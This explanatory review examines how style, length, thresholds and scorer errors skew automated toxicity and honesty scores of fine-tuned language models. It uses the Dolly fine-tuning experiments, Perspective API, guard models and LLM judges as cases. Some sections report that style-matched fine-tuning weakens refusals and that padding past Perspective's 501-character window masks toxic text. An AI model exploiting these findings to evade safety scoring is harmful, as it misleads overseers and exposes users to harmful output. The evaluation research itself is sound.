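# How style and length affect automated toxicity and honesty scores of fine-tuned language models

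## What scores toxicity and honesty, and how can style move the score?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at some task or give it a particular manner. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on customer-service transcripts, for example. The training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it produces, so that text resembling the examples becomes more likely. Style features of the examples can therefore carry over to the model's output. These are properties of the writing that can vary while the content stays the same, such as length, politeness, layout, dialect and the frequency of hedges, which are phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that signal uncertainty.

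Developers and researchers often test whether fine-tuning has made a model more toxic or less honest. A test can produce thousands of outputs, more than people can easily read, so an automatic system, called a scorer, usually labels or grades them. Scorers make mistakes, some of which depend on how a text is written. A change in the score after fine-tuning may therefore come from a change in the model's behaviour, its style, or both.

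### The usual comparison

The standard test gives the same prompts to the tuned model and to the reference model, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study. One scorer then grades both sets of outputs. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) ran a typical version of this test in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. They took small open models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned each one further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instruction-following records with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it trains only a small part of a model.

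Their 2,400 prompts included 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection for toxicity testing, and 1,000 more from the same collection with high scores for severe toxicity. The other 400 concerned race, age, gender and religion. Each model always produced its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) and stopped at 50 tokens. A single classifier scored every output from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as toxic.

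The two models have the same prompts, generation settings and scorer, so harder prompts cannot explain a difference in the toxic share. Apart from chance, the difference can come from one model writing more toxic text or from the scorer making different errors on each model's text. The 50-token limit partly evens out length, but not tone or vocabulary.

### Three kinds of scorer

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human-labelled comments to score text from 0 to 1. The best known is Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the API will stay in service until 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tool receives only a sentence or short text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before.

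*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how context can change whether text is toxic. "They should all be killed" looks toxic in isolation, but probably not after a sentence about having launched some experiments with a bug in them. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and score "Yes, they are" as harmless because it never receives the hateful question that this reply answers.

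A guard model, which is a language model trained to label content safe or unsafe, does receive the question. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. Its input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's response, the conversation itself, and the required output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The probability it assigns to that first word also serves as a continuous score. Because the policy is part of the input, a user can replace it without retraining the model, whereas a tool like Perspective API has a fixed policy.

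Later guard models return more information. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that adds a third label, "controversial", and reports on a separate line whether the response refused the request. Developers run guard models as live filters in products, but *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that they are also used to evaluate another model's safety. A guard model can assess a response token by token as it is generated or label the whole response at the end.

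The most flexible scorer is a language-model judge, a language model given written instructions to grade or compare outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three arrangements. The judge can pick the better of two answers to a question or declare a tie. It can grade a single answer. Or it can receive a reference solution along with the answer, which helps when the judge might not work out the right answer itself. A judge can also explain its verdict in writing.

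A judge grades whatever property its instructions define, so the same judge can score toxicity in one run and honesty in the next. Researchers usually use judges to score honesty, because the wording of a sentence like "The bridge opened in 1931" doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

### Thresholds, single grades and comparisons

Turning a score of 0.43 into a label requires someone to choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Raising the threshold lets more toxic texts through and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers often pick the threshold ad hoc, and that a Perspective score does not correspond to severity or to the share of annotators who would call the text toxic. Guard models with fixed labels also have thresholds. Qwen3Guard counts controversial cases as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so the reported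 rate of unsafe texts depends on the mode.

Thresholds make the effect of style uneven. Suppose a phrasing habit adds 0.05 to every score. With a threshold of 0.5, only outputs that would have scored between 0.45 and 0.5 change label, so the change in the toxic share depends on how many outputs lie in that band. Comparing average scores avoids this problem, and Hawkins and colleagues base their statistical comparison on the continuous scores partly because they distrust turning them into yes-or-no labels. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, though, because the average still rises by the full 0.05.

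An evaluator who uses a judge model must also choose between grading one output at a time and comparing two. Zheng and colleagues note that single grades may miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes, while the number of pairs to compare grows quadratically with the number of models. That growth hardly matters with only one reference model and one tuned model, so comparison is attractive. The judge also sees both styles side by side each time it compares outputs.

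Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of judge in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Their single-output judge grades from 1 to 7. Their comparing judge chooses A, B or a tie, and they run every pair in both orders so that a bias towards the first position does not decide the outcome.

### From error rates to a flagged rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a scorer that gives yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly toxic texts that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-toxic texts that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of toxic outputs, the scorer will on average report

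flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the share of texts that are toxic and correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless but wrongly flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8.75% of all outputs, of which 4.75 percentage points are false alarms.

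Lee and colleagues also show that the flagged rate is too high when p is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when p is above it. Here that threshold is 20%, so a scorer with this sensitivity and specificity overstates the toxicity of any model that is toxic less than 20% of the time.

An overstated rate need not spoil a comparison. If the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the constant part and leaves

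measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a scorer in this situation as a linear filter that multiplies a true change in the rate by Youden's J. This statistic from diagnostic testing equals 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for random guessing. In the example, J is 0.75, so a true rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise of 3.75 points. *Balanced Accuracy* recommends setting the scorer's threshold where J is highest on human-labelled examples.

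As long as J is positive, equal error rates shrink a real difference but keep its direction. When the true difference is zero, the expected measured difference is also zero, though a finite sample will show some difference by chance. Similarly, *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that in medical trials, misclassifying patients' responses at the same rates in both treatment groups pulls the estimate towards no effect, provided that the misclassification is independent of other errors.

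### What differential error does

That reassurance fails when the scorer has different error rates on the two models, a situation called differential error. Writing the reference model's quantities with R and the tuned model's with T, some rearranging of the identity gives three terms:

measured difference = J(R) × [p(T) − p(R)] + p(T) × [sensitivity(T) − sensitivity(R)] + [1 − p(T)] × [specificity(R) − specificity(T)]

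The first term is the real change, shrunk as before. The other two come only from differences in the scorer's errors on the two models, and they remain even when the models are equally toxic. A scorer artifact is a difference in measured scores caused by scoring errors rather than by a difference in the property being measured. One measurement can include both real change and artifact.

The table shows four invented cases. In each, the reference model has a true rate of 5%. The scorer has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on that model's outputs, so it flags 8.75% of them.

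| Case | True rate, tuned model | Sensitivity on tuned model | Specificity on tuned model | Flagged rate, tuned model | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, real rise | 10% | 80% | 95% | 12.5% | +3.75 points |
| No real change, more false alarms | 5% | 80% | 90% | 13.5% | +4.75 points |
| Real rise hidden | 10% | 60% | 97% | 8.7% | −0.05 points |
| Real rise reversed | 10% | 50% | 98% | 6.8% | −1.95 points |

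The flagged rate rises more in the second row than in the first, although the tuned model in the second row is no more toxic than the reference model. In the last row, the flagged rate falls even though toxicity doubles. An evaluator who sees only the flagged rates cannot tell which row applies. Epidemiologists face the same problem. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the direction of the error depends on the test's sensitivity in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

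When toxic outputs are rare, nearly everything the scorer grades is harmless, so a change in specificity moves the flagged rate much more than an equal change in sensitivity. If 5% of outputs are toxic, losing one percentage point of specificity raises the flagged rate by 0.95 points, while losing one point of sensitivity lowers it by only 0.05. The reverse is often true of honesty scores. If the score counts honest answers and most answers are honest, sensitivity (how often the judge recognises an honest answer) matters more.

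*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the identity also holds when the judge compares two outputs, if p is the share of pairs in which people prefer the tuned model. Sensitivity is then how often the judge agrees when people prefer the tuned model, and specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer the reference model.

Suppose people choose the tuned model and the reference model equally often, but the tuned model writes longer answers and the judge favours length. The judge might agree with people 90% of the time when they choose the tuned model and 70% of the time when they choose the reference model. The tuned model would then win 60% of the comparisons, although people chose it in only 50%. There is no second error rate to subtract here, so the judge's bias directly changes the result.

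### Why fine-tuning makes unequal errors likely

Using one scorer with one threshold on both models does not guarantee equal error rates. Fiedler's stricter condition is that the verdict may depend only on whether the output is truly correct, not on properties of the model that wrote it. For toxicity, this means that a harmless text must have the same chance of being flagged whichever model produced it.

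Fine-tuning can break that condition without any change to the scorer. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 2% of harmless texts in standard English and 12% of harmless texts in slang. If 10% of the reference model's harmless outputs are in slang, the classifier wrongly flags 3% of those outputs overall. If fine-tuning on informal chat raises the slang share to 60%, the classifier wrongly flags 8%. Its specificity drops from 97% to 92% only because the mix of texts changed. The same arithmetic applies to any style feature that the scorer reacts to and that fine-tuning makes more or less common.

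Subject matter can also move the score, because a tuned model may bring up different subjects and a scorer can be worse on some subjects than on others. This is one reason Collot and colleagues want the human-labelled set that tests a scorer to include responses from several models. Error rates measured only on the reference model's outputs may not hold for the tuned model.

### When style is part of the property

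Some effects of style on a toxicity score are accurate, depending on what the classifier is meant to detect. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, begins with "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment", and rudeness is largely a matter of manner. A tuned model that makes the same criticisms with fewer insults has become less toxic by that definition. The classifier that Hawkins and colleagues used has a narrower target, abusive speech aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, so a higher score caused by gruffness alone would be an artifact.

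Honesty has the same complication. A model that presents a guess as established fact misleads the reader about how much it knows, even if the guess is right. Removing "I'm not sure, but" from a guess therefore makes the answer less honest, and a judge of honesty should lower the grade. If the model had good grounds for the answer, the hedge was unnecessary and removing it should not lower the grade.

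Tripathi and colleagues call a feature a distractor only in relation to a stated criterion: adding it must leave the response equally good by that criterion. Assertive phrasing is a distractor when the judge's task is to check whether an answer has three paragraphs, but it may not be one when the task is to grade honesty. Rauh and colleagues similarly urge benchmark designers to specify what "toxicity" means in their own test, because a metric can end up measuring something other than the intended harm without anyone noticing. Without such a definition, there is no true rate p, and no way to tell which style-driven changes in a score are errors.

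## What happens to toxicity scores after ordinary fine-tuning?

Toxicity scores often rise after fine-tuning, even when the training data contain nothing toxic. The experiment by Hawkins and colleagues is one example, but a single classifier produced every score, so it is unclear how much of the rise is an artifact of that classifier.

### The Dolly experiment

Hawkins and colleagues tested two generations each of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. They trained each instruction-tuned model for one pass through the Dolly dataset. They also tested the base model, the version before instruction tuning, where the developer had released it. They scored toxicity with a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt for labelling text.

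The table gives the share of outputs that the classifier flagged as toxic. The last two columns show the change from the instruction-tuned model to the Dolly-tuned one on the severe and the random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Dolly-tuned | Severe prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.8% to 8.0% | 2.8% to 2.5% |
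| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% to 11.9% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.5% to 14.6% | 0.5% to 3.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% to 10.0% | 0.2% to 1.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% to 10.5% | 0.8% to 1.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% to 11.1% | 1.2% to 1.4% |

Toxicity scores rose by at least 2.5 percentage points for five of the six models. Gemma-2B's score rose most and ended above that of its base model. Llama-2-7B's score fell slightly, by 0.1 points according to the paper's text and 0.5 according to its table. The figures for the separate prompt sets agree with the table.

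The researchers fitted a t-distribution to each model's continuous scores and used Bayesian estimation to find the range of plausible differences between the two means. They call a difference credible when that range excludes zero, which it did for every model except Llama-2-7B. This accounts for chance but not for scoring errors, since a classifier that consistently over-scores one model's style also produces a credible difference. A t-distribution also gives little weight to outliers, which here are the toxic outputs. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on small shifts among the many low-scoring texts, and a change of style could easily cause such shifts.

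Numerical precision is another possible confound. Five of the six Dolly-tuned models have "bnb-4bit" in their names, a label for models stored at reduced precision, and the reference models do not, so precision may have changed along with the training. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Phi-3.5-mini lacks the label and its score rose too.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise. The models may forget their developers' safety training, which should move their rates back towards those of the base models. They may also pick up patterns from the new data, which should give models tuned on the same data similar rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B finished close to their base models, but Gemma-2B rose past its base model's rate. The six rates also moved closer together, ranging from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning on Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. If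 the classifier reacts to writing style, a shared style would also bring the scores together.

The researchers also scored popular variants that other developers had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. A version of Llama-2-7B tuned to remove its refusals scored 10.0%, against 6.3% for the original. A Gemma-2-2B variant with a similar aim scored only 0.8%, against 0.6%. Two language-specific versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one Chinese and one German, did not differ credibly from the original over all prompts. On the severe prompts, however, the Chinese version scored 10.2% and the German one 5.7%, against 7.2% for the original. In these results, the purpose of the tuning was not a good guide to how the scores changed, and the overall score did not show the changes on severe prompts.

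### Could scoring errors alone produce the rise?

Hawkins and colleagues report no human labelling of the outputs, so the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on each model are unknown. The following hypothetical shows how much that matters. Suppose that 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs were truly toxic both before and after Dolly, and that the classifier caught 80% of them each time. Suppose also that its specificity fell from 97.5% to 94.2%. The flagged-rate identity then gives

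before: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.025 = 4.05%

after: 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.058 = 7.28%

These rates nearly match the published 4.1% and 7.3%, with no change in behaviour. In a set of 2,400 outputs, 48 would be toxic, and the classifier would flag about 38 of them both times. The number of harmless outputs it flagged would rise from about 59 to about 136.

The results for separate prompt sets make this explanation less likely, though they don't rule it out. On the random prompts, the classifier flagged 28 of the Dolly-tuned model's 1,000 outputs. Even if all 28 were false alarms, specificity on that set would be about 97%. For overall specificity to fall to 94.2%, most of the extra false alarms would therefore have to come from the severe prompts. A change of tone that affected every answer equally would not produce that pattern.

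RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings taken from web text, and the severe ones contain a lot of abuse and profanity. A tuned model that continues in the same style may repeat the swearing without attacking any group. Such a text is harmless by the classifier's narrow definition, but a classifier that responds to individual words may flag it anyway. If the reference model answered the same prompt with a polite refusal, its text would contain no swearing to flag.

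The same explanation is much less plausible for Gemma-2B. If the true rate stayed at 1% and sensitivity at 80%, the share of harmless outputs that the classifier wrongly flags would have to rise from about 0.3% to about 8.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share only has to slightly more than double. Scoring errors could still account for part of Gemma-2B's rise, but they could account for all of it only if the style changed in an extreme way.

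Human labels would resolve much of this uncertainty. The classifier flagged only 99 of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs before fine-tuning on Dolly and 174 after, few enough for one person to read them all. If most of the additional flagged outputs were swearing not aimed at any group, the hypothetical would be close to the truth.

### How much does fine-tuning change the writing?

The hypothetical requires fine-tuning to change the model's writing, and there is direct evidence that it can change length. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B's answers to 50 school mathematics problems averaged 289 characters before supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and 426 after training on 1,000 examples. The training answers averaged 457 characters, so the model had moved most of the way to their length.

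Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one. In the same experiment, preference training without any supervised stage raised the average output length to 568 characters, much longer than the training answers. *Balancing the Budget* describes many of these outputs as rambling.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found a similar overshoot with direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training. On two datasets, the tuned models' answers were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The less strongly the training held a model to its starting point, the longer its answers became. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO makes answers 10% to 40%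 longer.

Preference training can also shorten answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares twelve preference-training methods on one benchmark. The starting model averaged 1,254 tokens per answer. Ten of the twelve methods reduced that average, including DPO, which cut it to 921, and another method that cut it to 516. The longest average after training was 1,588. An evaluator has to measure the change in length for each tuned model, because its direction varies.

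Fine-tuning can change the layout of replies more drastically. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned models on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then answered open-ended questions about dangerous activities with a single letter.

There is less evidence on how fine-tuning changes the wording of refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a refusal from a small Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly. When asked for something cruel to say about Asian students, the model called the user xenophobic and said "You should be ashamed of yourself". This is very different from the usual apologetic refusal, but a single example cannot show how common the change is.

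The evidence on hedging is only indirect. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 chat models 304 prompts that needed only a very short answer. The median amount of unnecessary text differed about tenfold between models, and the paper lists generic caveats and openings such as "As an AI language model" as examples of such text. Because the study compares different finished models, it shows how widely these habits vary but not how fine-tuning changes any one model.

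### What a 50-token limit can hide

The Dolly experiment limited replies to 50 tokens, so most of the added length that these studies measured could not have reached the classifier. But the limit makes the opening of a reply matter more, and fine-tuning may change openings. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning on Dolly removed a preamble that had been pushing offensive text past the limit.

Suppose that both models, given a severe prompt, would write the same offensive phrase 30 tokens into the substance of their reply. The reference model begins with 25 tokens of warning and apology, so it reaches the phrase at token 55, after the point where the evaluator cuts off the text. The tuned model has lost this preamble and reaches the phrase at token 30, before the cutoff. The complete replies contain the same phrase, but the toxic share would rise because of where the evaluator cut them, even if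 the classifier labeled both truncated texts correctly.

The hypothesis applies only to replies that refuse or warn at first and then go on to comply. If the reference model would have refused to the end, the tuned model's offensive reply is a real change. Generating complete replies from both models would show which case is more common. Like Hawkins and colleagues, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) used a short limit in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, stopping at 32 tokens when they measured toxicity with Perspective API.

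### Training on a style can really weaken refusals

The style of the training data can also cause a real loss of safety alongside a change in the model's style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 1,000 harmless instructions, rewritten to ask for a particular form, such as a list or a poem. They then sent the model 2,134 harmful requests, also rewritten in various forms, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

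The rate rose most when the harmful requests asked for the same form as the training data. A model trained on list requests became especially likely to write harmful lists, and one trained on poems became especially likely to write harmful poems. The effect was still strong when the requests for a list were paraphrased, so the model was not just responding to a fixed phrase. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to associate the form with harmless requests.

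In a larger run with 10,000 training examples per style, the rate for list requests rose by 28.0 percentage points when scored with GPT-4o, and by 26.4 and 25.9 points when scored with the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. For requests to write legal documents, the rise was between 56.7 and 63.0 points across the three scorers. The scorers could still share a bias, but their close agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one scorer produced the result.

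The researchers' remedy provides better evidence. They added 50 refusals, written in the same list style, to the 10,000 list-style instructions. The rate then fell by 3.6 points instead of rising by 28.0, and the model kept most of its improvement on ordinary list requests. If the scorers had been mistaking list-style writing for harmful writing, the rate should have stayed high. However, the added examples also teach conventional refusal wording, which scorers may recognise more easily.

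Xiao and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the same model and data that Hawkins and colleagues used, but they updated all the parameters instead of using LoRA. The attack success rate on their harmful requests rose by 41.6 points. When they limited how far training could change the first few tokens of a reply, the rate fell by 2.2 points. This suggests that the damage lies largely in the opening of the reply, where a model starts to refuse or comply. The result supports the idea that Dolly removes refusal preambles, but it also suggests that what follows is often real compliance, which would remain under a longer token limit.

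*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found more harmful answers after tuning Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, this time with LoRA and with StrongREJECT, a scorer that grades how harmful a reply is. Tuning on Dolly therefore probably makes this model less safe. These results don't show whether it also makes the model more toxic, because a polite answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is unsafe but contains no abuse.

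### Scoring the same kind of model in two ways

Fraser and colleagues tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly, then gave both models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The benchmark's language-model judge classified whether each reply fulfilled the request. The researchers also used Perspective API to score the toxicity of replies that fulfilled hate-speech requests.

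Both models fulfilled many more unsafe requests after tuning. Mistral's replies to the hate-speech requests also became more toxic, both on average and at the extremes. The Llama model's average toxicity changed much less. The average covers only fulfilled requests, so a model that fulfils more of them can still produce more toxic text in total.

The judge correctly labelled the scolding reply quoted above a refusal, but Perspective gave it 0.548, enough to count as toxic at a 0.5 threshold. A death threat that the same model wrote on request scored only slightly higher, at 0.571. Perspective counts rudeness as toxic, so 0.548 may be a fair score for a reply that insults the user, but it would be a false positive if the score were used to detect hate speech.

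To check whether the tuning procedure itself caused the rise in fulfilled requests, Fraser and colleagues replaced Dolly's human-written answers with answers the Llama model had generated, then trained the model on those. The rate of fulfilled requests ended up only slightly above the starting point. Something new in the human-written answers was therefore responsible, but the experiment cannot separate their content from their style. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama models that differed only in the random seed for training fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, so a gap of that size between two single training runs could be due to chance.

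The clearest scoring failure involves models that learned to answer in single letters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to score replies to 1,840 safety questions. After multiple-choice tuning, the share it rated unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and from 6.8% to 35.8% for a larger one. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many of the replies rated unsafe were single letters that were useless to the user. Llama Guard 3 had rated these replies unsafe because the models could no longer answer properly.

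Incoherent replies are easy to catch because they tend to have high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting it. But the scorers also diverged on models tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that leaves replies in ordinary prose. As a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained, Llama Guard 3 classified fewer of its replies as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge classified more requests as fulfilled. Both can be right, since a model can answer an unsafe question harmlessly. Scores also depended on the choice of questions. Llama Guard 3 rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics problems as safer than its reference model on one set of questions and less safe on another.

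Some researchers now repeat their evaluation with a second judge. *DataShield* (2026), a study of which training examples make fine-tuning risky, uses GPT-4o as its main judge and repeats the safety evaluation with Google's Gemini-3.1-pro. A second judge can expose errors specific to the first, but not errors caused by a style that misleads both.

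## How do text length and classifier updates change a toxicity score?

Perspective API became the standard toxicity classifier in research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. Its scores depend partly on text length and have shifted over the years as Jigsaw retrained the classifier. A tuned model that writes longer answers can therefore score lower or higher than its reference model even if the two are equally toxic. The direction depends on how much of each answer the classifier processes and how the evaluator combines the scores.

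### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw launched the API in 2017. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes the current version as a transformer that builds its own word pieces from individual characters. It returns separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat.

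Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the models, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have labelled toxic. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training comments required only one of these conditions, so a rude remark that would drive nobody away could enter the dataset as toxic.

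Researchers disagree about whether the score is calibrated, meaning that it can be read as a probability. If it is, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat Perspective as calibrated because Jigsaw adjusts its output with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from the raw output to the observed share of toxic texts. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection.

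Both descriptions can be true, because a score can be a correct probability for an even mix and a wrong one for any other mix. If the toxic and non-toxic texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, Bayes' rule gives the conversion

odds that a text is toxic = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

where s is the score and p is the true toxic share of the collection. If 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, an output that scores 0.5 has only a 5% chance of being toxic. A score of 0.7 means 11%, a score of 0.9 means 32%, and only a score of 0.95 means an even chance. This is one reason to prefer a high threshold. *Digital Guardians* gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for research, but Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 and many later studies copied them.

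The conversion never changes which of two texts ranks higher, so poor calibration alone does not invalidate a comparison between two models. The comparison is invalid if the classifier's errors differ between the two models' texts, and differences in length commonly cause this.

### Why model answers are an unusual input

Jigsaw designed Perspective for online comments, mainly to help human moderators. A language model may produce an essay, a story or a numbered list. Rauh and colleagues doubt that Perspective gives meaningful scores for generated text that differs substantially from comments in length, topic or style. They note that the books in one of DeepMind's training collections had a higher average toxicity score than text closer to Perspective's training data, such as news and Wikipedia.

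Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, found a similar pattern in the data they used to train models at Nvidia. About 18% of the samples from one book collection scored 0.5 or higher, compared with less than 1% of the samples from Wikipedia. Some of that gap is probably real, since novels contain insults and threats. But a villain's threat isn't aimed at the reader, and a model tuned on fiction could score as more toxic just because it writes such threats.

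Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgements. Three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the model outputs, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65, respectively. The weaker match on model outputs is consistent with the concern that Perspective is less reliable on unfamiliar text, although the samples are small and may have differed in how much toxic text they contained.

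Length was already an issue in an early training set of 127,820 comments. Jigsaw slides published by Data Council, a conference organiser, list "length matters" among the set's imbalances. Jigsaw responded by adding text from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed was non-toxic.

*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), a study of posts on the message board 4chan, used Perspective rather than classifiers trained on tweets, expecting it to handle long texts well because its training comments had no length limit. That expectation is sensible, but training on such comments doesn't guarantee that the API processes all of a long text.

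### Text after the first 501 characters

Adding harmless text to a toxic post can lower its toxicity score. In *Hacker's Paradise* (2023), Talas and Hutchings studied song lyrics on Hack Forums, an English-language cybercrime forum, and labelled 120 posts by hand to check Perspective's scores. One post full of swearing had scored only 0.18. It had a few harmless lines before the lyrics, and when the researchers deleted those lines, the score rose to 0.63.

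Talas and Hutchings then added harmless placeholder text to the start of every post. Scores fell further as they added more. Once the padding reached 501 characters, every post received the same score, whatever came after it. When the padding was 501 blank spaces, that score was 0.14. The API returned no warning, because its documented limit is 20 kilobytes, and its response indicated that the score covered the entire text. They concluded that only the first 501 characters affect the score, and reported this to the Perspective team as a bug.

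The sudden switch to a constant score is hard to explain without a length limit. But the test used only English text at one point in time, and Jigsaw may have changed the limit before or since. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite the same test for the figure and add that Jigsaw's documentation omits it. An evaluator can repeat the padding test in a few minutes while the service is still running.

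The limit matters only for answers that exceed it. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, the average answer was within the limit after supervised fine-tuning (426 characters) but over it after preference training (568 characters).

The loss of sensitivity can be large for much longer answers. Suppose that 5% of each model's answers contain one short toxic passage, equally likely to be anywhere in the answer, and that the classifier catches 80% of the passages it processes. If the reference model writes 500 characters per answer, the classifier flags 4% of its answers. If the tuned model writes 2,000 characters per answer, only a quarter of the toxic passages fall within the classifier's 500-character limit, and it flags 1%. The tuned model appears much safer, although the share of toxic answers is the same.

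As with the 50-token limit in the Dolly experiment, a longer or shorter introduction can move the substance of an answer across the 501-character limit, even if the total length stays the same.

### One score for a long text

Harmless text can also lower the score of toxic text that the classifier does process, an effect called dilution. When 200 characters of placeholder text were added to the start of a long post, they made up about 40% of the 501 characters that counted toward the score. The scores fell even though much of the post's original opening was still among those characters.

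Whether dilution is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Jigsaw defines toxicity by how likely a comment is to drive readers away, and one insult in a long, otherwise friendly comment may well be less likely to do that than the same insult alone. But if the evaluator wants to know whether an answer contains any abuse, dilution is a problem because it makes the classifier more likely to miss abuse in longer answers.

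One possible solution is to split long texts into chunks and average the scores. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this on ten documents of 2,168 to 9,917 characters. They scored each document whole, in 5,000-character chunks and in 2,000-character chunks, and weighted the averages by chunk length. The table shows four of the ten documents.

| Document length | Scored whole | 5,000-character chunks | 2,000-character chunks |
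|---|---|---|---|
| 3,971 characters | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.261 |
| 6,964 characters | 0.221 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| 9,644 characters | 0.259 | 0.284 | 0.388 |
| 9,917 characters | 0.085 | 0.243 | 0.205 |

Scoring the ten documents whole, in 2,000-character chunks and in 5,000-character chunks produced three different toxicity rankings. The 9,644-character document scored highest whole and in 2,000-character chunks, but the 6,964-character document scored highest in 5,000-character chunks. All five documents longer than 5,000 characters scored higher in chunks of either size than whole.

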